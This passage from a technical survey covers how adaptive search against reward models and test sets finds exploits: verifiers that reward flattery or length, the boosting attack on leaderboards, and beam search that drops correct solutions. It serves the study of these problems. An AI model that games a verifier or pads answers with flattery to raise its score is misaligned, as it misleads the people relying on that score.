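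Noise can also hide a feature's effect on the score. If the feature raises the score by only one standard deviation of the noise, the luckiest of 100 candidates without it will usually score higher than a candidate that has it, and the search will build on the wrong one.

The generator must also be able to reach the blind spot through small changes that keep existing features while adding new ones. Suppose each rewrite in the three-feature example keeps each existing feature only half the time, and the search accepts a rewrite only if the score rises. The average number of draws then grows from 183 to about 530. If a rewrite keeps old features no more often than a fresh sample would contain them, the average returns to about a million.

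Showing a model its earlier answers does not always help. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent answers to competition maths problems with answers that a model wrote after seeing its previous ones. The prompts asked the model either to answer again or to find and fix problems in its last answer, but gave it no scores. Independent sampling did better, and asking the model to find and fix problems was worse than just asking for another answer. Any advantage of adaptive search therefore has to come from the scores and outweigh whatever the model loses by rereading its own work.

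Finally, the choice of method matters most when the budget is neither very small nor very large. With ten draws, neither method is likely to complete the three-feature exploit: the chance is 0.09% for adaptive search and 0.001% for parallel sampling. With 100 draws, the chances are 25% and 0.01%. With 1,000, adaptive search has a chance above 99.9%, while parallel sampling has a 0.1% chance. With ten million, both methods are almost certain to find it.

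### Correct solutions get the same help

The main objection to this argument is that the arithmetic isn't specific to exploits. If a correct solution needs three features and the score rises with each, feedback shortens the search for it by the same factor as it would for an exploit.

Feedback can help a search reach the correct solution before the exploit. Suppose the correct solution needs the three features above, while the exploit is a single trick that appears in one sample in 10,000 and earns no partial credit. Parallel sampling produces the exploit 100 times as often as the correct solution. The adaptive search finds the correct solution in about 200 draws, with only a 2% chance of drawing the exploit in that time.

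The results reverse when the correct solution depends on one rare insight and the exploit can be built up in pieces. Parallel sampling then finds the correct solution first, and the adaptive search finds the exploit first. Feedback favours whichever output the search can reach through more steadily rising scores.

Most theory about stepwise search concerns the favourable case. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when a process verifier values every partial answer correctly, sampling step by step can take exponentially less computation than sampling whole answers. In some problems with H steps, sampling whole answers takes at least 2^H tries, while sampling step by step takes about two tries per step.

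Dughmi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a search with two verifiers, a score that takes few resources to compute and an exact check that takes many more. The search draws responses in growing batches and sends the top-ranked ones to the exact check until one passes. Its expected resource use is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that responses with higher scores are at least as likely to pass as those with lower scores. A blind spot that gives exploits the highest scores violates this condition. The exact check would still reject the exploits, but the search would spend resources checking them before it reached a correct response.

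### When errors win

When a search finds both a correct solution and an exploit, the exploit has the advantage if true quality has a ceiling and the error does not. Suppose an answer earns one point for each of three good features and 0.1 points for every flattering sentence, without limit. The search improves the answer at first, since a good feature is worth ten times as much as a flattering sentence. Once the answer has all three features, every further rise in the score comes from flattery.

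True quality in this example stays at three points, so the extra search is useless rather than harmful. It becomes harmful if answers have a maximum length and flattery starts to replace content. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that the form depends on how likely it is that the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

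Limiting how far a search moves from the original generator does not always help. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score very high with almost no gain in quality, even under a KL penalty. Because the theorem is about which policies exist, it does not depend on the search method.

Errors also get the top scores when the verifier becomes less accurate away from its training data. Two of the four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explain why adaptive search is more exposed to this. In one, *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leaves the range where score and quality were correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the change can be sharp and so hard to anticipate. Best-of-N mostly returns outputs that the generator might plausibly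 have written, which are the ones most likely to be in a verifier's training data, whereas stepwise selection with the same amount of text can reach much stranger outputs.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Among independent samples from the generator, a longer answer may still be more informative, so picking it can help. But a search that pads an existing answer raises its score without adding information, which breaks the correlation the reward model learned.

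The other two mechanisms matter less here. *Regressional* Goodhart results from noise, which also affects independent sampling. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a generator that deliberately manipulates the verifier. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that a robot controller can select actions its verifier overrates. Each time the robot replans, a model proposes N short sequences of actions. The verifier predicts where each would lead, scores it for safety and progress, and picks the highest-scoring one. In one case, as N rose from 5 to 50, the verifier's score for the chosen actions kept rising, while an unperturbed simulator's score for the same actions fell. This is stepwise selection,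 since each choice determines the situation in which the robot makes the next one. But the paper compares small and large N, so it doesn't show that feedback between steps caused the simulator's score to fall.

An example from Rohatgi and colleagues isolates the effect of feedback. The generator writes a string by choosing *a*, *b* or *c* at random for each letter, and a correct string contains no *c*. The process verifier correctly rejects strings containing *c* but slightly overrates any partial string that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, stepwise sampling writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, the search produces about 5,238 *a*'s instead of about 5,000, which is almost five standard deviations too many.

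Sampling whole strings and rejecting those that contain a c would avoid this drift, but it would take impossibly long. The extra a's are harmless here because every string is still correct, but if each a stood for a slightly misleading sentence, an error too small to notice at any one step would shape the entire output. The drift, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the string's length, and experiments have tested for similar growth in real decoders.

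### Finding an exploit and staying with it

Finding an exploit once does not make parallel sampling more likely to produce it again. Each sample has the same one-in-a-million chance of drawing the three-feature exploit, so the expected share of exploits stays at p however long the sampling continues.

An adaptive search makes its next candidates by changing the best one it has. If each change keeps a given feature 90% of the time, about 73% of the candidates made directly from the first exploit it finds will also be exploits, up from one in a million before that discovery.

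This share matters most when someone checks several top candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a stronger verifier re-examines the top ten. If parallel sampling produced one exploit among them, removing it leaves nine other candidates. After an adaptive search, all ten may be versions of the same exploit, so the verifier would reject them all.

Concentration can also protect a search from exploits. If the search finds a correct solution first and then mostly tries variations on it, it may produce exploits unlike that solution less often than parallel sampling does. A search with a large budget can run for a long time without finding an exploit that the same number of independent samples would have contained.

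### Feeding back the answers that score well

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how a search concentrates. It studies sequential reward filtering, in which a generator answers the same question repeatedly. Whenever a reward model scores an answer above a threshold, the search adds that answer to the prompt for later attempts. At the end, the search returns the highest-scoring answer.

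One analysis treats the generator as a mixture of writing styles, each with a fixed share of the training data and its own probability of producing each answer. The generator infers from the answers in its prompt which style to continue, so examples from one style make it more likely to continue in that style.

Suppose one style makes up 1% of the mixture and gives the correct answer once in 1,000 tries, while the other styles practically never do. The generator alone finds the answer about once in 100,000 draws, and in the worst case no parallel method can do much better. A sequential method could need as few as about 1,000 draws, the same as sampling only from the best style. No prompt can do better in this model, because prompts only change the weights of the styles.

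Let $M_{\text{par}}$ and $M_{\text{style}}$ stand for those two numbers, and let $\bar n$ be roughly the number of draws it takes to collect enough high-scoring examples to identify the style. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Yu and colleagues prove that on hard problems, where $M_{\text{par}} > \bar n$, a version of their method needs at most about

$$M_{\text{style}} + \sqrt{\bar n\,(M_{\text{par}} - M_{\text{style}})}$$

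draws. If $\bar n$ is 1,000, that is about 11,000 draws instead of 100,000. On easier problems, parallel sampling would find the answer before the search had collected its examples, and the theory predicts no advantage.

The result assumes that every answer whose reward is above the threshold is more probable under the best style than under any other, by at least a fixed ratio. If that ratio is 10 and the best style starts with a share of 1%, its share is at least 9% after one accepted answer, 50% after two and 91% after three.

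An exploit that passes the threshold can break this assumption, since it may come from a different style. The same calculation then favours the wrong style, and three accepted exploits could take it from 1% to 91%. Yu and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it. They write that with a misspecified reward, the search preferentially keeps answers that exploit the reward model, and these steer later answers towards the "hacked mode". In the extreme, they add, scores stay high while task performance declines.

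Their model also limits how much feedback can increase the chance of an exploit. A prompt can raise a style's share to at most 100%, so an exploit from a style that starts at 1% can become at most 100 times as likely. This is much less than the million-fold limit for ten stepwise choices, because the generator in this model only imitates earlier answers and never combines features of several or improves on one.

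In experiments on maths and science questions with up to 128 answers per question, filtering generally gave higher accuracy than best-of-N or a method that fed back every answer. On some of the harder question sets, the other methods caught up when the number of answers was large. The prompts told the generator that its earlier solutions might contain errors, which should weaken any tendency to copy them. Filtering still did best on MATH-500 with a more neutral prompt.

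Two variations tested on MATH-500 came closer to showing the risk. One replaced the process reward model with a weaker model that scored only finished answers. Accuracy dropped slightly at large budgets, and Yu and colleagues suspect overoptimization. The other removed the threshold and always fed back the three highest-scoring answers so far, which lowered accuracy at every budget, especially the small ones. They attribute this to hard problems, where all three answers may be wrong and the generator then repeats the same mistake.

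## How much faster can feedback overfit a fixed test set?

In a machine-learning competition, participants submit predictions, see a score, and use it to improve their next submission. The score is computed on a fixed set of labelled examples, the test set, which serves as the verifier. Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science, includes proofs of how far such feedback can inflate scores.

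Suppose the organiser has n examples and keeps their labels secret. A submission labels every example, and its score is the share it gets right. True quality is the accuracy the same method would have on fresh examples from the same source. The score differs from true quality because a finite sample doesn't match its source exactly. For example, if the sample happens to contain unusually few blurred photos, a model that fails on blurred photos will score too high.

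These errors are random when the organiser draws the sample, but they stay fixed afterwards. Two submissions that agree on an example always get the same credit for it, so similar submissions have similar errors, which a search can exploit.

### Submissions chosen in advance

If a participant chooses a submission before the organiser draws the test set, each example is an independent trial. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a large error:

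$$P(|\text{score} - \text{accuracy}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For k such submissions, the union bound applies: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

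$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. With 4,000 labels and 95% confidence, the error is at most 2.1 percentage points for one submission, 3.5 for 400 and 4.7 for a million. Parallel sampling overfits a test set very slowly.

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once submissions depend on earlier scores. Those scores contain information about the labels, so the next submission is not independent of the labels. The union bound doesn't need independence, but the individual bounds it adds up are no longer valid.

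Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, repair the argument by counting every submission that a participant might have made. A score on n examples has n + 1 possible values, so k rounds of a fixed strategy can lead to at most about $(n+1)^k$ different submissions. That collection exists before the organiser draws any labels, which means that Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to all of it. The resulting error is of order

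$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1)}{n}}.$$

The number of submissions now appears outside the logarithm. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, this guarantee allows an error of 64 points, so it is useless in practice.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple "boosting attack" which shows that overfitting can grow as √k. A participant submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits a final list that takes the majority vote of the kept lists on each example. Blum and Hardt prove that the final score exceeds 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The attack is named after boosting, a technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

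If a test set's 4,000 labels are coin flips, no method can truly do better than 50%. The score of a random guess at all the labels has a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ law for the largest of N Gaussian errors gives an estimate of about 52.7% for the best of 400 such guesses, a little above the best guess's true average of 52.3%.

About 200 of the 400 guesses score above 50%, and those average 50.63%. When they vote on each example, about 101.3 of the 200 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the majority is right 57.1% of the time. On fresh labels, the majority vote and the best single guess are both right 50% of the time.

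The attack needs 401 submissions to reach 57.1%, which is nine standard deviations above average, while independent guessing would need about 10¹⁹.

Only the last submission uses feedback. The first 400 are a parallel sample, and best-of-N would return the highest-scoring one. The attack gains its advantage by using all 400 scores to build a new submission.

A search that uses much more feedback can overfit the test set more slowly. Suppose a participant starts from one random list, changes one label at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. Every submission after the first then depends on earlier results. The table gives average scores on the 4,000 random labels.

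| Submissions | Best single guess | One label at a time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 100% | 71.4% |

With ten submissions, feedback gains nothing. With 400, the majority vote does much better than the one-label search, because each random guess tests all 4,000 labels at once. The one-label search overtakes the majority vote after around 800 submissions and eventually recovers every label, but it works only if the organiser reports scores precisely enough to show a change in a single label.

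The attack is weaker with more than two possible labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of submissions needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, over the range that matters most in practice. They also attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, using an existing model to narrow the likely labels for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. With two classes and random labels, the same ratio of submissions to examples gives the 7 points in the table.

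### Limits on any defence

An organiser could try to stop such attacks by not reporting exact scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) borrows methods from data privacy that randomize each answer so that it reveals little about any one example. With n examples, an efficient method of this kind can accurately answer on the order of n² questions about the population, even when each question depends on earlier answers.

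No efficient method can do much better in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate on much more than n³ adaptively chosen questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which matches what the privacy methods achieve. When the questions don't depend on earlier answers, exact sample averages stay accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n.

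Both proofs assume, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both construct an analyst who recovers the organiser's hidden examples one by one. The analyst uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated films and software back to the buyers who leaked them. The codes supply questions whose accurate answers reveal one of the examples. The analyst then leaves that example out of later questions and repeats the process. Eventually the organiser has almost no unrecovered examples left to answer from, and the analyst can easily find a question that gets a badly wrong answer.

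Unlimited computing power does not help the organiser if each example has enough attributes. However, these results concern the worst case, in which the analyst knows the population in advance and wants to break the system. For 4,000 examples, n² is also 16 million questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid the hardness results by requiring accuracy only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their mechanism, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

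The margin limits how much participants can learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can improve at most about 1/η times, and every other reply contains no new number. This cuts the collection of possible submissions from about $(n+1)^k$ to very roughly $(kn)^{1/\eta}$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give an error of order $\sqrt{\ln(kn)/(\eta n)}$, and the margin itself adds up to η. Choosing η to make the two equal gives a total error of order

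$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions is again inside the logarithm, but the cube root makes this a weak guarantee for small test sets. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the formula gives 15 points before any constants, about twice what the boosting attack gains against exact scores. The theorem becomes useful only with many more labels or submissions.

The Ladder did much better in an experiment. Blum and Hardt generated 12,000 random labels, used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard, and ran the boosting attack against two mechanisms. The first reported scores to five decimal places, as the competition website Kaggle did. The second was a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a significance test. Since the Ladder gives scores only for new records, they changed the attack on it to combine only the guesses that set records.

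The Kaggle-style score of the final submission rose far above its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels. Under the Ladder, the error stayed within what chance would produce for the best of 400 random guesses. Each new best score is harder to beat, so 400 random guesses would set only about six or seven records even if the Ladder required no minimum improvement, and a vote among so few guesses gains far less than a vote among 200.

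*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that makes the Ladder overfit severely on small samples. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) gives another practical attack and a version of the Ladder that resists it by adding noise to the comparisons and the reported scores. The noise also improves the guaranteed error from roughly $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithms.

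When a benchmark has several criteria, a submission can be the best in many different ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards whose users can weight the criteria as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test-set size still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria exceeds some multiple of log k, it grows with √k, the same as for answering every question.

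The experiment to test this used data from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two language models at random. As in the boosting attack, only the final router used feedback, by taking a majority vote of earlier ones. One leaderboard showed an overall score only when it set a new record. The other showed the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task.

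After 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, the final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with task-by-task feedback and 49% with overall records only. It never ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a margin of half a point reduced the rates on one benchmark, HELM Capabilities, to 67% and 8%. A verifier that reports several scores may therefore be easier to overfit than one that reports a single score, even if it reports only improvements.

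### What happens in real competitions

Ordinary participants usually overfit far less than this. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on photo quality with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The organisers scored submissions on 3,600 public examples during the contest and on 8,400 private ones at the end. The top submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of overfitting, but the difference could be due to chance.

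Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made the same comparison for 120 Kaggle competitions. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the gap was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the few competitions with large gaps either had tiny test sets (one had only 90 public examples) or had not split their data at random.

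One of the largest competitions had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples. If those submissions had been random guesses at yes-or-no labels, a majority vote would have gained about 14 points. The actual gap among the top tenth of submissions was about one point.

Roelofs and colleagues found that gaps between public and private scores were often larger than their model of chance predicted, especially among top submissions. But that model treated submissions as independent, and similar submissions tend to make the same errors, so some of the excess may not be due to overfitting.

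Some teams have overfitted public leaderboards in practice. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

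Academic benchmarks have no private leaderboard, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by repeating the original procedures in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models kept almost the same order, and the newer, more accurate ones generally lost less, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop. On CIFAR-10, each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

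Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. Their results are strong evidence against overfitting that grows over time, though they can't rule out an equal amount in every model. The Kaggle comparison avoids this problem because most of its public and private examples came from random splits of the same data.

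Researchers have offered several explanations for the lack of overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm. Hardt and Recht add that real models tend to fail on the same examples, so a new submission reveals less about the labels than a random guess would. Feldman and colleagues suggest that having many classes limits overfitting, and also think that a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to find a sophisticated attack by accident.

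The first explanation may not apply to an automated search, because a program can use every score it receives, including tiny differences that a person would ignore. The second explanation may apply quite well, since candidates from one language model often resemble each other. None of these studies tested automated search against a fixed set of problems, so they are only weak evidence about how it would behave.

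### From test sets to reward models

Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a reward model also has to generalize from limited and possibly biased comparisons. Some of its errors therefore come from the particular comparisons sampled and would change with a new sample, but its systematic errors would remain.

The independence problem applies fully to reward models. A reward model's measured accuracy on responses chosen without its scores doesn't guarantee its accuracy on responses that a search produced using those scores, even after a single round of feedback.

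The formula $\sqrt{k/n}$ doesn't carry over to reward models, where the true rate could be higher or lower. With random labels, learning about one label doesn't help predict any other, so the attack has to gather information about every label. A systematic error can be much easier to learn. If a reward model overrates flattery, a search that discovers this on one prompt can use it on thousands of others. But the boosting attack has to combine submissions by majority vote on each label, and there is no obvious way to combine 200 essays like that.

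The reassuring result for parallel sampling doesn't carry over to biased verifiers either. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between a score and its population average, but a biased verifier's average is itself wrong, so adding examples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Searching against a reward model can also do more harm than the boosting attack, because it can make outputs worse, while the boosting attack leaves accuracy on fresh labels at 50%.

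The Ladder is a poor defence against systematic errors for a similar reason. It withholds small improvements because chance variation in the sample mostly produces small ones, but systematic errors can produce large ones. The program that skipped nearly all of its transactions scored five times the baseline, and the Ladder would have reported that score at once.

The theory applies most directly to a search that improves one prompt or program against a fixed set of problems and scores it by its average result. Such sets are often small. Suppose there are 100 problems, and each of 400 candidates has an independent 50% chance of solving each one. The best candidate will score about 65% by luck, even without any feedback.

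## What happens when a verifier steers generation step by step?

Unlike a fixed test set, a process reward model can score unfinished solutions, so a search can act on its scores dozens of times before it has an answer. Any of these scores can send the search towards an exploit. A score can also make the search drop a line of reasoning that would have led to the right answer, and beam search cannot go back to a line it has dropped.

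### Wider beams and worse translations

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem years before anyone steered language models with reward models. A translation system writes one word at a time, and beam search keeps the partial translations to which the system assigns the highest probability. This probability acts as the verifier, and a wider beam finds translations with higher probability.

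*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that quality peaked at beam widths of 30 to 50 in almost all cases and then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) puts the turning point earlier, at a width of 5 or 10. Shorter translations tend to be more probable because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) cites a 2019 result by Stahlberg and Byrne, who searched exhaustively for the most probable translation and found that it was an empty string in more than half of cases.

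The most probable output can still be rare. Suppose the empty string has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and every other translation has at most 1 in 20,000. A hundred independent samples would include the empty string only about 1% of the time, but an exhaustive search for the most probable output would return it every time.

Copying is another blind spot. Some training data contains untranslated sentences, so systems learn to copy their input. In an English-to-French system that *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) examined, copies made up 2.6% of outputs with a beam width of 1 and 3.5% with a width of 20. On the clean portion of the data, quality improved as the beam widened. More search did harm only where it could find bad outputs that the verifier mistakenly scored highly.

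### Beam search with a reward model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition maths questions, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. With a budget of 16, for example, beam search wrote 16 candidates for the first step, kept the best 4, wrote 4 continuations of each, and repeated this for up to 40 rounds. This generates about as much text as 16 independent solutions. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer, then chose the answer with the highest total.

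At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often fell behind best-of-N.

The average combines very different results on easy and hard questions. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the generator solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N, and on the hardest level neither method made much progress.

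They attribute the decline to exploitation of the reward model. On easy questions, most samples are already correct, so a stronger search can improve quality only slightly and mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the reward model has learned to score highly. On harder questions, the generator seldom finds the answer unaided, so guidance helps more than the reward model's errors hurt.

The outputs support this explanation. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. But Snell and colleagues present these as examples and do not report how common they were. They also do not compare the two methods at equal verifier scores, so beam search may have damaged accuracy only because it raised the score faster.

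Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which generates up to three more steps after each candidate and scores the candidate by where those steps lead. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of compute, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. The researchers suggest both that the extra steps used up the budget and that the strongest search exploited the reward model most, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

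Their first reward model was trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, and even best-of-N, which samples solutions independently, exploited it easily. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's, so they trained a replacement on PaLM 2's own solutions.

### Discarding correct solutions

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied the other way a verifier can mislead beam search, by making it drop correct solutions. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school-level problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH.

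They steered each generator with two kinds of verifier. A value model estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would end in the correct answer. It learned from 50 to 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled only by their final answers. A process reward model, trained on a public dataset of step labels called Math-Shepherd, predicted whether each step was correct.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. With a single finished solution on GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model had coverage more than 20 percentage points higher than independent sampling. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search guided by the value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, where independent sampling overtook it at only four solutions.

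The table gives the search's lead in coverage on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest. For the last two rows, Yu, Li and Wang left problems at the tested level out of the training set.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
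| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficits generally grow with difficulty and are larger for levels missing from training. The process reward model did worse than the value model, possibly because the Math-Shepherd data is noisy and lacks some labels.

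The comparison favors search because it counts only finished solutions. The search wrote eight candidates at every step for each finished solution, so with 32 finished solutions it chose among 256 candidates per step. Independent sampling would have looked even better if both methods had generated the same amount of text.

A large beam can do worse than the same number of independent samples because all 32 of its solutions may descend from the same first step. If that step is wrong, most of them will be wrong too. The risk of losing every correct path also grows with the length of the solution. If the verifier keeps at least one correct path in 97% of rounds, a correct path survives ten rounds 74% of the time and thirty rounds only 40% of the time. This limits the beam's coverage, but not that of independent samples.

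Yu, Li and Wang then examined the problems that searches guided by the value model failed to solve. They called an unfinished solution valid if at least one of several random completions reached the correct answer, using 4 completions on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated valid paths and discarded them all. In the rest, it had failed to generate a valid path at some step. The labels are imperfect, since a path whose completions succeed 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16. However, the result was similar for both generators and all the problem sets.

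With the beam fixed at eight paths, generating more candidates left coverage flat or lowered it. The larger pool contained valid paths on more problems, but the verifier did not rank them highly enough for the search to keep them.

These failures don't require an exploit, because a verifier that underrates correct steps can make a search drop every correct path without overrating anything. Such errors affect best-of-N less, because it scores only finished solutions, and one well-scored correct solution is enough. Coverage also doesn't show whether the surviving wrong solutions scored high. Still, pruning makes exploits more dangerous, because once a search has discarded its correct solutions, none remain to outscore an exploit.

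Choosing survivors almost at random worked better than keeping the top scorers. Yu, Li and Wang replaced strict ranking with random sampling that favored higher-scoring candidates, much as particle filtering does. At their highest setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be selected than one with a score of 0. Even so, the share of selection rounds that kept a valid path rose by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the unfamiliar levels.

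If 16 of 64 candidates are valid, eight picked at random will include at least one valid candidate 91% of the time, but the eight with the highest scores can all share one mistake that the verifier misses. Yu, Li and Wang measured the effect of random selection on individual rounds, so it remains unclear how much a full search would gain from it.

### How wide should a beam be?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for the point at which widening a beam starts to do harm. They suppose that one of n candidates is correct and the rest are wrong, that the correct one is better by Δ, and that the verifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The luckiest wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Setting this bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates,

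$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The result depends strongly on the verifier's accuracy. It is 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. In the beam search, each of k paths gets k continuations, so n = k², and the beam widths for these three cases are 1, 2 and 9.

The bonus is real, but selection doesn't necessarily get worse beyond this point. An inflated top score matters only if it makes the search choose worse candidates. When Δ equals σ and there are 16 candidates, far above the formula's limit, the one correct candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time, while a random pick would be correct only 6% of the time.

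Adding candidates appears harmful in this model because the number of correct candidates is fixed at one. A real generator that is right one time in 16 will produce more correct candidates as it writes more. With Δ still equal to σ, the highest-scoring candidate is then correct 6% of the time with one candidate, 23% with 16 and 46% with 256. As with best-of-N, a wider search can do worse than a single sample only if the verifier's errors favour wrong answers.

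Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as conservative because beam search keeps several candidates, and more than one may be correct. This makes the formula a safer guide to when search will help, but it also means that exceeding the limit is no reason to expect harm.

Their experiments used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects. They compared two ways of scoring steps: the generator's own perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is under that model, and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd. The table gives accuracy with no selection and with a beam width of 4.

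| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The verifier clearly matters, but these results don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and inferred each verifier's useful beam width from whether search had helped. The accuracy losses with perplexity as the verifier are only about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors, treating the runs as independent, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, they point to systematic error, since independent noise should not push accuracy below that of a single sample.

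The baseline also limits what the results can show about feedback. A width of 1 means a single sample, while a width of 4 means 16 candidates at every step. Best-of-16 with the same process reward model might have gained as much or more.

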